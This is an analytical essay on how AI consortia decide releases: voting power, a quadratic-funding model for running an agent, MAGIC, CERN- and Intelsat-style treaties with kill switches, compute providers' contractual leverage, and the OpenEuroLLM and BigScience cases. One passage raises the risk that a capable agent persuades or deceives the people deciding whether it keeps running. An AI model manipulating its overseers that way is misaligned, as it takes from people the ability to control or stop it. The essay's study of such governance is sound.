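The examples so far gave each member one vote, but governments especially have often insisted on more votes for the largest contributors. According to *Lit review of some international organisations*, the earliest international bodies required unanimity, and majority voting spread from the technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Commodity organisations began to weight votes after the First World War. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank started with weighted votes at the end of the Second World War, and developing countries opposed weighted voting in the 1960s and 1970s.

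A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. Suppose Alder has 50 votes, Birch 30 and Cedar 20, and a motion needs 67. Alder can pass it with either Birch (80 votes together) or Cedar (70). Birch and Cedar have only 50 between them, so nothing can pass without Alder.

The Banzhaf index measures power by counting how often a member is essential to a winning combination. When Alder votes with only Birch or only Cedar, both members of the pair are essential. When all three agree, only Alder is essential, because either of the others could leave without changing the result. That makes five cases, three for Alder and one each for Birch and Cedar, so their power is 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, and Birch has no more power than Cedar despite having ten more votes.

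Small changes in the quota, here the number of votes a motion needs, can have large effects:

| Votes needed | Alder (50) | Birch (30) | Cedar (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 71 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 81 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

When a proposal needs 71 votes to pass, Cedar still has a fifth of the votes but no power, because Alder and Birch can pass anything together and neither can pass anything with only Cedar's support. When it needs 81, every member has a veto.

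The index treats every combination of members as equally likely, which is seldom true. If Alder and Birch both gain from speed and always vote together, Cedar's vote will rarely decide the outcome, even at a quota of 67.

Alder's veto matters most for safety in this example. If release is the default, Alder alone can block any safety requirement. If a release needs approval, Alder alone can stop it, and so can Birch and Cedar together. With a quota of 67 out of 100, the members can prevent any single veto by giving nobody more than 33 votes. A company that supplies half of the money and staff may refuse to join on those terms.

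### A ceiling that the vote cannot raise

Some limits could lie outside the vote. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, August 2026) builds this idea into a mathematical model of how people could jointly control an AI agent that is already in use. In each round of the model, people who want the agent to run pay into one account and people who want it stopped pay into another. If the supporters win, the agent receives a limited amount of compute for the next round.

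To reduce the influence of wealth, the model adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares each total. Five supporters who give 4 units each contribute 20 units of money and produce (5 × 2)², or 100, units of support. One objector who gives 36 units of money produces 36 units of opposition.

Net support must reach one margin to start the agent and another, no larger, to keep it running. Suppose the margins are 40 to start and 10 to continue. With support of 100 and opposition of 36, net support is 64 and the agent starts. If a second objector then gives 4 units, the opposition rises to (6 + 2)², or 64, and net support falls to 36, which is too low to start the agent but enough to keep it running. A third objector with another 4 units raises the opposition to 100, which reduces net support to 0 and stops the agent. If the third objector later withdraws, net support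 returns to 36, but the agent stays off because a restart needs 40.

The gap between the margins only partly favours safety, although Chandra and colleagues describe it as tilted that way. It prevents the agent from switching on and off with every small change of opinion, but it also lets an agent keep running with less support than it needed to start. A group that cared only about caution would require the higher margin both to start the agent and to keep it running.

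The safety ceiling is more useful for a consortium. An outside certification caps the compute the agent may use, and no contribution can raise that cap. If the agent fails the certification, it stays off however many people support it. An AI consortium could apply the same principle by letting its members vote on a model's release only after the model has passed an agreed test. Somebody would still have to set the test and certify the result, so part of the dispute would shift to who should do this.

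The scheme is supported by proofs but has not been tried on a real group. The main theorem assumes that everyone knows how much the others gain or lose from the agent. Chandra and colleagues consider this kind of market unsuitable for catastrophic and irreversible harm, which rules out using it to decide on a release of open weights. They do list a scientific consortium among the groups that might adopt the scheme for a running agent. They name manipulation as the central unsolved problem, because a capable agent might persuade or deceive the people whose contributions decide whether it runs. If special chips enforce the decision by accepting only signed permissions, whoever holds the signing key ultimately controls whether the agent runs.

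### One project for the world: MAGIC

A good voting rule in one consortium does not bind the others. Suppose eight consortia could each release the same dangerous model, and each had a 5% chance of approving it because of a faulty test. If their tests fail independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 34%. Bostrom and colleagues see the same problem between countries, where the country with the most favourable view of a step is the most likely to allow it.

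Some writers have therefore proposed a single international project. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed giving one institution the exclusive right to develop advanced AI and banning everyone else from training models with more than a set amount of compute. They suggested a limit of 10^24 operations, which some models had already passed at the time. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition but roughly means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

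MAGIC has the most cautious default of any of these proposals. It would first try to build provably safe models that are as capable as existing ones, and move on to more capable models only after succeeding. If it could not prove that a model was safe, it would stop building and wait for new evidence.

The proposal contains no voting rule for deciding when a proof is good enough. *Taking control* (2023), which also recommends MAGIC, would let innovation go ahead once world leaders and AI experts have judged it safe and beneficial. Much depends on whether both groups must agree and how many leaders must approve. If every member state had to approve, one mistaken or self-interested government could block a safe model, and the ban would stop anyone else from building it. A simple majority rule could let states with similar commercial interests approve a dangerous model.

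The main argument for MAGIC is that it would end the curse between rival projects and much of the pressure to race. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a single laboratory may find fewer good ideas than many competing ones, and that safer designs may be slower to develop. They also acknowledge that wide membership makes a ban more effective but secrets harder to keep, so they would let many states join the ban but few people take part in the most sensitive research. They do not address whether governments would accept any of this. The compute limit would also need to fall over time as developers learned to get the same capabilities from less compute.

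### A CERN for AI

CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, is a less drastic model. Member states founded it in 1954 to share equipment that few could afford alone. Under its founding convention, each state has one vote in the governing Council, regardless of its contribution. Most decisions need a simple majority of the states voting, but a few, such as appointing the Director-General, need two-thirds of all members.

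When each state has one vote and a majority decides, no single state can veto an ordinary decision, and a group of small states can outvote the largest contributors. In an AI project, a majority of states with no AI industry could adopt a safety requirement over the objections of the one or two that expected to profit most. They could also vote to relax a requirement to get access to the model sooner. Equal votes may also deter the countries whose chips and laboratories the project needs most from joining, since they have the least to gain from sharing control.

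CERN's record is only partly relevant to safety. Chatham House notes that CERN has concentrated on fundamental science and providing very expensive infrastructure, not on technical standards or benchmarks. Its Council has not had to decide whether to publish something that anyone could copy and misuse, such as the weights of a powerful AI model.

European supporters of the idea also want different things from it. Irgens and Hoos, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, call for a large public research centre that would reduce Europe's dependence on AI from elsewhere, and they criticise the Commission for using CERN's name for much smaller plans. A centre meant to reduce that dependence might put speed ahead of caution.

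The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* pays more attention to control. It proposes a board of members' representatives to protect the institution's mission, and two independent expert boards, one for keeping the work in line with that mission and one for scaling and deployment. The expert boards would work through public feedback, which suggests that they would advise and criticise rather than veto decisions. Independent experts could help with the problem of shared commercial interests because they have no product to release. But if the members can overrule them, their influence depends on how embarrassing it would be to do so. The members could require the experts' approval before any release, which would give the experts more power without letting them run the project.

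### The Intelsat model

Intelsat, an international organisation that built and ran a network of communications satellites, gave its members unequal votes. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set it up in 1964 under temporary agreements. Each member's votes depended on how much it used the system. The members first estimated this from international telephone traffic, which gave the United States a clear majority.

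Forethought, a research organisation, puts the initial US share of the votes at 60.1%, but about 61% fits its other figures better. New members could together take at most 17% of the votes, and the founders' shares would all shrink in proportion. If new members took the full 17%, a US share of 61% would fall to 50.6%, just above the guaranteed minimum of 50.5% that Forethought reports, whereas 60.1% would fall to 49.9%.

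The United States could block any decision but could not take the most important ones alone. Fourteen kinds of decision needed its votes plus another 12.5%, so at least some European countries had to agree. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra share dropped to 8.5% if the members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the United States could then go ahead with their votes and no European support.

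This let the Europeans delay a launch but not prevent it. An AI consortium that copied the rule for releases would give worried members 60 days to persuade the others or finish a test. After that, the largest member and a few allies could publish the model. A safer version would lower the threshold only for decisions that the members could later undo.

In practice the members took most decisions unanimously, but the voting rules still mattered because everyone knew what would happen if the talks failed. The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system, but their technology was too far behind.

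Forethought favours the model because a dominant country accepted it and it worked. The members agreed to form the organisation within two years of the US law committing the country to a global system, and the organisation achieved global coverage by 1969. They moved quickly because few countries took part and the temporary agreements postponed the hardest disputes. The permanent agreements, in force from 1973, capped the US share at 40% and added an assembly in which each country had one vote.

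That sequence may be hard to repeat. All sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the allies had reason to value a promise to renegotiate later. If the leading country's advantage in AI grew, that country would have less reason to give up votes. Forethought also raises this possibility and lists other differences: AI matters more to the military, private companies own most of the chips, and the United States depends more on its allies for chip manufacturing than it did for satellites. That dependence would give the allies more bargaining power but could also slow the talks.

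### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the model into a draft treaty. It is labelled a work in progress, with a warning that many of its details are probably wrong. The founders would be the United States and eight allies: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would agree not to use more than 10^27 operations to train an AI model without the project's approval, a limit a thousand times higher than MAGIC's.

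The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that keep to the rules, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to shares, except that shares bought by companies would carry no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Deploying a model or releasing its weights would need a two-thirds majority.

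Requiring a two-thirds vote for releases is a cautious default, because a model is not released if the vote falls short. All nine founders together would have 67% of the vote, just above the threshold, so if no other country supported a release, even one small founder could block it.

The way the project counts the companies' shares could undo this protection. Suppose companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only the shares that carry votes. The United States would then have 52 out of 77, or 67.5%, and could approve a release by itself. The main text of the proposal prevents this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, which is six out of nine. The draft treaty omits that requirement, so under its rules the allies could not block a release in this case.

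The draft also requires two-thirds of the votes to adopt the project's scaling policy, the rules on what safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. The United States could therefore block any policy it considered too strict. The draft does not specify whether training could begin before the members had agreed on a policy. If it could, a failure to agree would favour safety at release but speed during development. The members could fix this by adding a sentence that forbids any large training run until they have adopted a policy.

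In addition to votes, Forethought proposes encrypting the weights, if that proves technically feasible, and dividing them among the founders so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. This would remove the unilateralist's curse among the members, because none of them would have a working copy to publish.

The proposal also calls for giving the leaders of all founding members access to kill switches in the data centres, mainly to stop the United States from seizing the project after it succeeds. If each of the nine could use them alone, though, the curse would apply in its other form. At the 10% error rate from the earlier example, there is a 61% chance that at least one founder would wrongly shut down a safe project. Requiring two founders to act together would lower that chance to 23%. A shutdown also leaves the weights intact, so the members could restart the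 project if the shutdown proved to be a mistake.

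## How can a funder or compute provider impose a requirement without a vote?

The funder, Harbour, and the cloud company, Northgate, cannot vote or propose motions, but Northgate can refuse to switch on its cluster until the members agree to a safety test. The worse off the members would be without Northgate, the more burdensome a test they will accept.

### How much a consortium will accept

Suppose the project is worth 100 to the members with Northgate's cluster and 60 with their outside option, after paying the normal rent in both cases. They would accept a safety requirement that costs them 30, since that leaves them with 70, but would walk away from one that costs 50, since that leaves them with only 50. They will accept a requirement only if it costs them less than 40. In general, if V is the project's value with this provider, O is its value with the outside option and c is the cost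 of the requirement, the members accept only if V − c is greater than O, so c must be less than V − O.

Now suppose a rival offers the same compute at the same rent with no requirement, and switching costs the members 5. Their outside option rises to 95, so the limit falls to 5. A more valuable project would not raise the limit, because the members could move the project to the rival and still lose only 5.

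Northgate could then insist on a short safety plan but probably not on an eight-week test, unless its rivals demanded the same. The market is now tighter than that. Mondaq's *GPUaaS*, a 2026 legal briefing on renting AI chips, reports that demand for the best chips exceeds supply and that small or irregular customers can find access very expensive. A consortium that needs one cluster for four months falls into this group of customers.

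Any extra rent comes out of the same 40. If Northgate charges 25 more than the normal rent, the members will accept a requirement that costs them at most 15. Northgate therefore has to choose between money and safety, and the members can offer extra rent to avoid a requirement. When a test would cost the members 30 but is worth only 10 to Northgate, both sides gain if the members skip it and pay 20 in extra rent instead. It is harder to persuade a charity like Harbour to drop a requirement for money.

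The relevant cost of a requirement is its net cost to the members, after subtracting any benefit they get from it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models bargaining between the provider of an AI model and the firms that build on it. Accidents cost the firms money but not the provider, and the firms are willing to pay the provider for extra safety training. A supplier's customers may therefore want part of what it planned to impose.

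The limit is the most that Northgate could get. To see what it might get, suppose the two sides divide the 100 between them, and assume that a requirement is worth as much to Northgate as the members lose by accepting it. If neither side had an alternative and they bargained as equals, each would get 50. Now suppose the members can also use a slow cluster elsewhere, which makes their outside option 30. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, predicted that an outside option makes no difference unless the bargainer would actually take it, and their experiment largely supported this. The members would not give up 50 to get 30, so they still get 50, rather than the 65 they would get if they received their 30 plus half of the remaining 70. If their outside option is 60, they would leave rather than accept 50, so Northgate has to let them keep 60 and gets 40, which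 is the limit.

Real bargaining is less predictable. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* (Abreu and Manea) studies a seller who can trade with either of two buyers. Suppose Northgate's cluster is worth 100 to the consortium and 70 to the next customer. The simple theory predicts that the consortium gets it for 70, but when the parties can respond to one another's earlier behaviour, any price from 50 to 100 is possible, and so is a costly delay. Northgate also has to guess the members' outside option, which they have a reason to exaggerate. If it asks for too much, they leave and train the model without any requirement.

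### How leverage changes as the work proceeds

A provider's leverage usually grows once the members have committed to that provider, then falls sharply when they have the finished model. The figures below are invented, and the project's value is fixed at 100 throughout. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a partly trained model from which training can resume.

| Stage | What the members could do without Northgate | Value of that | Costliest requirement they would accept |
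|---|---|---|---|
| Before the contract | Wait for another provider | 60 | 40 |
| Halfway through training, no portable checkpoint | Start again elsewhere | 20 | 80 |
| Halfway through training, portable checkpoint | Resume elsewhere | 85 | 15 |
| Model trained, only copy on Northgate's servers | Go to court for the weights | 10 | 90 |
| Members hold the weights and plan a hosted release | Rent servers elsewhere | 95 | 5 |
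| Members hold the weights and plan an open release | Publish them | 100 | 0 |

Economists call the danger in the second row "hold-up". Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), illustrates it with a power plant built next to a coal mine. Their contract cannot list every impurity that might matter, and ten years later the plant needs coal with less ash. The mine's owner can charge a high price for it, because the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open and coal from elsewhere is expensive to transport.

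Northgate's contract might promise a number of chips for four months without specifying when maintenance may take place or how fast engineers must repair a failed network. Northgate could use those gaps to press for a test that the members never agreed to, although a court might object. Hart's theory assumes that the power plant's owner foresees such pressure and may build at an equal distance from several mines, despite the higher transport costs. Consortium members could similarly pay extra to keep their code working on two providers' chips. A provider with a reputation for adding requirements halfway through would therefore find its next customers less dependent on it. Writing the requirement into the contract at the start avoids that problem, but the provider then has to accept the lower limit of 40.

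Portable checkpoints protect the members, but moving them can be difficult. Mondaq's *Portability Of AI Compute Infrastructure In AI Acquisitions* warns that a provider's own chip designs and custom networks can tie customers to it, and that switching may take significant engineering work. The members would also need an available cluster to move to. Before signing, they could ask for the right to copy every checkpoint to their own storage, but Northgate might reasonably refuse to allow copying until it has seen the test results.

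Prepayment can strengthen either side. Suppose the members have paid 20 in advance and lose it if they leave. Resuming elsewhere is then worth 65 instead of 85, because they pay for the same months twice, so they would accept a requirement that costs them up to 35 instead of 15. But if Northgate must refund the 20 whenever it stops supply, the members lose nothing extra and Northgate has a reason to keep the run going.

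The provider's own investment can also make its threat less believable. If Northgate has built a data hall to the consortium's design, stopping the run may leave it with an empty building. The members will take the threat seriously only if they think Northgate would rather accept that loss than supply an untested project. Harbour has a similar problem after its first payment, since that money achieves little if the project fails. Aid donors in a similar position have often kept paying governments that broke their conditions, partly because they wanted the projects to succeed.

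When a model is released only as a hosted service, the company running the servers keeps some control over it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, finds that four large vendors already let a platform restrict access to approved organisations, projects or individual keys, and revoke it later. Once the weights are published, a provider can no longer recall the model by withholding compute. Sastry and colleagues point out that a single copy needs relatively little compute to run, and that cheap further training can make a published model less safe. For a supplier worried about misuse, the most valuable requirement may therefore be a trial period in which the members host the model before publishing its weights.

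### What each clause can compel

A **condition precedent** is something that must happen before the provider owes anything. Northgate's contract could let it keep the cluster switched off until the members have hired an outside laboratory to test the model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a compute provider could ask a developer for proof that it has notified the government of a very large training run before giving it access. *Future of Compute Review* (Heim and Anderljung, 2022) advised the British government that any public compute fund should review projects more strictly the more compute they request. Conditions like these can make members prepare, but they lose their force once met. If the contract asks only for a test plan, Northgate cannot use the condition against members who later ignore the plan.

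A **stage gate** applies the demand again later, when more is known about the model. It can also change how the members vote. In the earlier example, Birch and Alder voted against the eight-week test because it would have cost Birch $1 million and Alder $3 million. Suppose Harbour holds back $6 million of its $60 million until the laboratory has run the test, and the members share the money equally. Refusing the test would now cost Birch $2 million, so it votes in favour, and with Cedar's vote the test passes. To win over Alder as well, Harbour would have to hold back more than $9 million.

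The members might delay the test and hope that Harbour gives in. Watson's *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options* gives some reason to think that the original terms can survive. In his example, a manufacturer has agreed to pay an inventor 9 for a product worth 10, but only once it starts production. It could stall and bargain for an equal split. But if the inventor expects the manufacturer to produce anyway, she has no reason to accept less than about 9. The equal split is also a stable outcome in his model, so the result depends largely on what each side expects of the other. It would help Harbour to make clear from the start that it won't renegotiate. A stage gate becomes useless after the last payment, or earlier if another funder offers to replace the money.

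A gate needs criteria that both sides can verify. Hart describes a study by Kaplan and Strömberg of venture capital contracts, which often give the investor more votes or control of the board if earnings or net worth fall below a stated level. If the company does very well, the investor gives up most of its control. A consortium's contract could likewise give Northgate the right to pause the run only if the model scores above an agreed level on a test for dangerous capabilities.

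**Covenants** are continuing promises about conduct, such as keeping the weights encrypted, reporting serious incidents within a day or publishing nothing before the test. They apply between gates and can outlast the supply of compute, so Northgate might still be able to sue over a release a year after the supply ends. It might not win much, because courts generally compensate a party for its own losses, and Northgate's loss from a dangerous release could be small even if the public's is enormous. A court order against publication would help only if Northgate learned of the plan in time.

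**Acceptable-use terms** are a provider's standard rules for all its customers. TechTarget's *Business vs. provider* lists terms for AI platforms that mostly concern what people do with a finished service, such as creating malware or fraudulent content. Skipping a safety test during training would not obviously break them. Heim and colleagues argue that compute providers could add rules on AI development to their terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a law. Northgate could use such terms to forbid certain kinds of training on its cluster, but once the members take the model elsewhere, they are bound only if a separate covenant or licence still applies.

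**Audit rights** can require the members to hand over records and test results or admit an inspector. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a guide for organisations outside the EU, recommends them together with duties to report incidents and retain records. An audit can reveal that the members skipped a test, but it does not oblige them to run one. Northgate therefore also needs the right to act on the findings, and it must receive them before the weights leave its servers.

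The quickest of these further rights is **suspension**. Heim and colleagues consider it highly feasible for a provider to cut off a customer's account, and they describe milder steps such as slowing access or switching off a single workload. When they wrote, a provider could not target a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. Suspension can force the members to stop and talk, and Northgate can reverse it if the alarm proves false. The contract should specify who pays for the idle chips. Making the members pay gives them a reason to settle quickly, whereas Northgate may end the suspension too soon if it has to pay. Suspension is of little use if the members can resume from a recent checkpoint on another cluster.

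**Termination** works mainly as a threat. Once Northgate ends the contract, it has nothing left to withhold, and the members may finish the run with a less careful provider. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* also recommends that contracts include support for moving to a new supplier after termination, which protects customers but weakens the threat.

A **repayment** clause can still penalize the members after Northgate and Harbour have supplied everything they promised. A clause requiring members who publish an untested model to return Harbour's $60 million would deter them if they have the money and expect to gain less than that from the release. It would deter them much less if the grant went to a separate company they had set up with no other assets. Harbour could claim the money only after the release, so even a successful claim would not prevent it.

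### Members who never signed

A contract normally binds only the parties that sign it. If only Alder signs with Northgate, Birch and Cedar have promised Northgate nothing, even though they work on the same model.

Northgate can require Alder to put the same terms into its agreements with the other two, using what lawyers call a flow-down clause. If Birch then ignores the test, it breaks its agreement with Alder, and Northgate can hold Alder responsible for failing to enforce it. Northgate may have no claim against Birch itself, though, unless that agreement also gives Northgate rights. The clause therefore depends on Alder's willingness to confront a partner. Businesses already pass restrictions down this way. According to TechTarget, companies that use an AI provider's service usually impose acceptable-use terms on their own customers.

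A supplier can also impose a condition on its customers' customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* describes an August 2026 Wall Street Journal report on a programme in which NVIDIA guarantees new data centres a minimum revenue in return for a share of anything above it. NVIDIA reportedly told some of the participating cloud companies that they could lease its chips only to customers it had approved. An AI developer renting from such a company would have no contract with NVIDIA but would still need its approval. Some of the cloud companies objected that they should choose their own customers. NVIDIA denied pausing the programme.

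Alternatively, Alder can sign as coordinator and accept liability for whatever any member does. If an untested release would cost Alder $20 million in damages, it has a reason to vote for the test, even though the test leaves it $3 million worse off. It would probably also ask Birch and Cedar to promise to reimburse it, which would give them a reason to comply too. This arrangement fails if Birch and Cedar can outvote Alder and have made no such promise, or if Alder cannot pay. Alder also cannot relieve the others of their legal duties. According to *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, a contract can divide tasks and liability between organisations but cannot change the role that the law gives each of them.

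A member that has not signed Northgate's condition may still comply to protect its relationship with Northgate, for example if Birch runs its own products on Northgate's servers. Even a member with no such tie has to accept the condition if the shared model cannot be trained anywhere else. A public supercomputing centre with its own chips would be much harder to influence. Northgate may also get a second chance to set terms if a member leaves. According to Mondaq, compute contracts often forbid the customer from transferring them without the provider's written consent. If Alder leaves halfway through, Birch and Cedar may therefore need Northgate's permission to take over the cluster, and Northgate could ask for a test in return.

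### Is this power legitimate?

One argument for outside conditions is that they can correct a consortium's decision. Alder and Birch voted down the eight-week test although it was worthwhile for the group as a whole, and a funder or compute provider could reverse that outcome by insisting on the test. Heim and colleagues argue that compute providers have ethical responsibilities and could also be useful to regulators. Sastry and colleagues add that subsidised compute needs oversight even when it goes to universities and charities, because poorly supervised grants in other sciences have sometimes paid for unjustifiably risky research.

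Critics see this as control by unelected companies with their own interests. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) describes infrastructure as a gatekeeper that determines what developers can build, who can build it and on what terms. The reported NVIDIA condition illustrates the worry. NVIDIA reportedly preferred to spread capacity over several smaller AI companies rather than let one large customer take most of it. This might be good for competition, but it would also suit a chip maker that does not want to depend on a few powerful buyers. According to the same report, people inside NVIDIA worried that the arrangement might attract antitrust scrutiny.

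The sharpest dispute so far began early in 2026, when the Pentagon, an Anthropic customer, demanded the right to use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) treats this as a dispute over whether a private supplier has the authority to withhold uses that the law permits. In February the President ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's systems, and the Secretary of War designated the company a supply chain risk. The government also began work on procurement rules that would make suppliers grant irrevocable rights to all lawful uses, which would remove their power to withdraw. Anthropic kept its own models out of the uses it had banned but could not stop the Pentagon from using other companies' models, and TechTarget reports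 that the Pentagon turned to more accommodating providers, including OpenAI.

The complaint that suppliers are unelected has less force when a supplier constrains a consortium than it does in that case. Alder, Birch and Cedar are also unelected, and the people a bad release would harm have no vote in their assembly. A supplier that can only refuse adds a second check to a private decision. The complaint is stronger when a supplier chooses which projects may exist, or uses a safety clause to obtain data, revenue or favourable treatment for its own products.

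Supporters also reply that the members consent, since they can refuse the contract. That argument weakens as the provider's leverage grows. If the members can switch providers at a cost of 5, their consent is real, but the provider can ask for very little. If no other cluster exists, the provider can ask for nearly anything, because refusing means giving up the project. A condition strong enough to stop a determined consortium therefore needs a justification besides consent. A provider can make a reasonable case for a requirement that addresses serious harm to outsiders, applies equally to all its customers and was public before they signed. Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the risks of controlling compute, and they similarly want such controls used only for risks that justify acting in advance, with procedural safeguards.

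Heim and colleagues mostly propose that providers enforce rules set by governments, which answers part of the complaint. But government restrictions can still be broad or poorly explained. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic disabled two of its models for customers worldwide, reportedly because a US export control directive required it to limit them to US nationals. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) reports that the security concern behind the directive was still unclear three days later.

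## What safety conditions have funders and compute providers set in practice?

Funders and compute providers attach written conditions to their support for AI consortia, but the published conditions mostly concern openness, reporting and efficient use of compute. There seems to be no published case of either requiring a consortium to pass a test for dangerous capabilities before training or releasing a shared model. Biologists have worked under stricter funding conditions for decades, and some researchers have proposed similar conditions for public compute.

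Conditions set for other purposes can be mistaken for safety requirements. One test is whether the condition would delay a dangerous model that breaks no other rule. A duty to publish the weights would not, and it could increase the danger because nobody can recall published weights. Rules on data usually protect privacy or copyright, rules on location keep work or control within certain countries, and rules on commercial use determine who may profit. A supplier could end a project for breaching any of these conditions, but a project that met them all could still produce a dangerous model.

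### OpenEuroLLM

The EU supports OpenEuroLLM with money and compute. The project's reported budget is €37.4 million, of which the Digital Europe Programme pays €20.6 million, or 55%. The members have to raise the rest. In slides from June 2025, ÚFAL lists the co-funding as "25/50%", which probably means that small companies cover a quarter of their own costs and other members cover half. The Czech education ministry and other national agencies pay part of the members' share. If the European Commission stopped paying, the project would lose just over half its budget.

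The compute comes from a different body, the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), which the EU runs together with most European states. According to ENCCS (2021), a Swedish centre that trains users of EuroHPC's supercomputers, EuroHPC owns or part-owns the machines, computing centres in the member states run them, and EuroHPC's Governing Board decides who may use the EU's share of computing time.

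By June 2025, OpenEuroLLM had received 3 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one AI chip running for one hour) on Leonardo in Italy and 1.5 million on LUMI in Finland. In December 2025, OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced a further allocation of over 10 million GPU hours across Leonardo, LUMI, Jupiter in Germany and MareNostrum 5 in Spain. For comparison, the final training run of BLOOM, the BigScience model, took about 1.1 million GPU hours.

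Several sets of terms apply at once. Digital Europe projects sign a standard agreement with the Commission, which does not normally publish its agreements with individual projects. For compute, EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* lists users' general duties, and each centre adds its own rules, including CINECA (2024), which runs Leonardo. OpenEuroLLM's largest allocation is "strategic access", which EuroHPC can grant without a competition to projects it considers important to the EU. The closest published precedent is EuroHPC JU's *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 65/2024* (2024), which covers Destination Earth, a project to build a digital replica of the planet.

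| Terms | What the project or user must do | What the supplier can do |
|---|---|---|
| The EU's standard grant agreement | Follow the law and high ethical standards, report on progress and costs, keep records, admit auditors | Reduce the grant, suspend payments or end the agreement |
| EuroHPC's general duties | Credit the machine in publications, help to publicise results, submit a final report | Depends on the call for proposals |
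| Strategic access, as granted to Destination Earth | Use the time steadily, disturb other users as little as possible, credit EuroHPC in set words | Cut the allocation if the project leaves time unused |
| Access policy of the centre that runs Leonardo | Accept the policy, including later changes | Make any reasonable change at any time; a user who objects can stop using the machines |

Of the terms in the table, only the ethics clause in the grant agreement comes close to a safety requirement. It might cover a reckless release, but it does not require any specific safety test, so the Commission would have to argue afterwards that skipping one was unethical. That would be hard if the model were no more capable than others already in public use.

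The Destination Earth decision also refers to conditions in an assessment by EuroHPC's Executive Director, but does not reproduce them. EuroHPC could have set a safety condition for OpenEuroLLM in the same way without outsiders knowing.

Safety is not a separate criterion in EuroHPC's competitive route. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) invites work with a focus on "ethical" AI, but assessors judge proposals on excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation. A reviewer could still mark down a careless project for poor implementation.

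The firmest requirement on OpenEuroLLM is probably openness. The EU funded the project to produce an open-source model, and ÚFAL promises in its slides that it will be open source "in full", with data anyone can inspect. This could work against safety. If a late test revealed a dangerous capability, the members would have to publish the weights anyway or break their promise, unless the Commission agreed to change the plan. A funder that requires openness could avoid this problem by making an exception for models that fail an agreed test.

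Some of the project's obligations come from the law and would apply whoever paid for it. LUMI's *Open LLMs for transparent AI in Europe* presents the future models as compliant with European rules. Those rules include the EU's AI Act, under which a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must test it for systemic risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

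OpenEuroLLM may never reach that threshold. If the chips run at 40% of their peak speed, 10 million GPU hours come to about 4.5 × 10^24 operations on Leonardo's older chips, or 1.4 × 10^25 on Jupiter's newer ones. A single model would therefore need about 7 million GPU hours on Jupiter to reach the threshold, but the project is dividing its computing time between four machines and many smaller experiments.

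Several bodies each have some power to enforce these terms. The Commission controls the EU's money, the Governing Board controls the strategic allocation, and each centre can cut off access only to its own machine. Five EuroHPC centres are also members of the consortium, so if one of them suspended the project, it would be acting against its own partners.

OpenEuroLLM has also become harder to stop. Under the competitive call, EuroHPC allocates time for six months, so a project has to ask for more time regularly and EuroHPC can attach a new condition each time. The strategic allocation guarantees compute for the rest of the project, according to OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026). The members have also built software for training across several clusters so that they do not depend on any one cluster. These choices are sensible for research, but they weaken each supplier's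 leverage. EuroHPC's best remaining chance to set a condition will come when the project asks for more time. OpenEuroLLM's coordinator, Jan Hajič, describes securing enough compute for the final models as a significant challenge.

The effect on safety so far is hard to see. In its first year the project released datasets and small reference models with 2 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts). It plans to release a model with 8 billion parameters and then a larger one. The first models are far weaker than the best open models, so a test for dangerous capabilities would probably have found none. The project's first year therefore gives little evidence of whether the EU would stop a dangerous release.

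ÚFAL's slides include the line "Models released based on evaluation results". It appears among plans for language benchmarks, with no pass mark or indication of who decides, so it probably refers to model quality rather than safety.

### BigScience

Two French public bodies, GENCI and CNRS, supplied the compute for BigScience. GENCI buys the country's research supercomputers, and CNRS, the national research organisation, runs one of them, Jean Zay, through its computing institute IDRIS. Hugging Face valued the compute grant at about €3 million. In 2022 the participants trained BLOOM on 384 of Jean Zay's chips for about three and a half months.

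The main condition for computing time on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, is openness. Researchers who publish their results can use French public supercomputers for free, while companies that want to keep their results private normally have to pay. BigScience planned to publish its model from the start, so this condition placed little burden on it.

The BigScience rules that resemble safety requirements came from the participants. One working group dealt with ethics and law, and the participants adopted an ethical charter setting out values such as inclusivity, openness and responsibility. Members then drafted a licence that turned some of these values into terms for users. There is no sign that GENCI or CNRS demanded either document in return for the compute.

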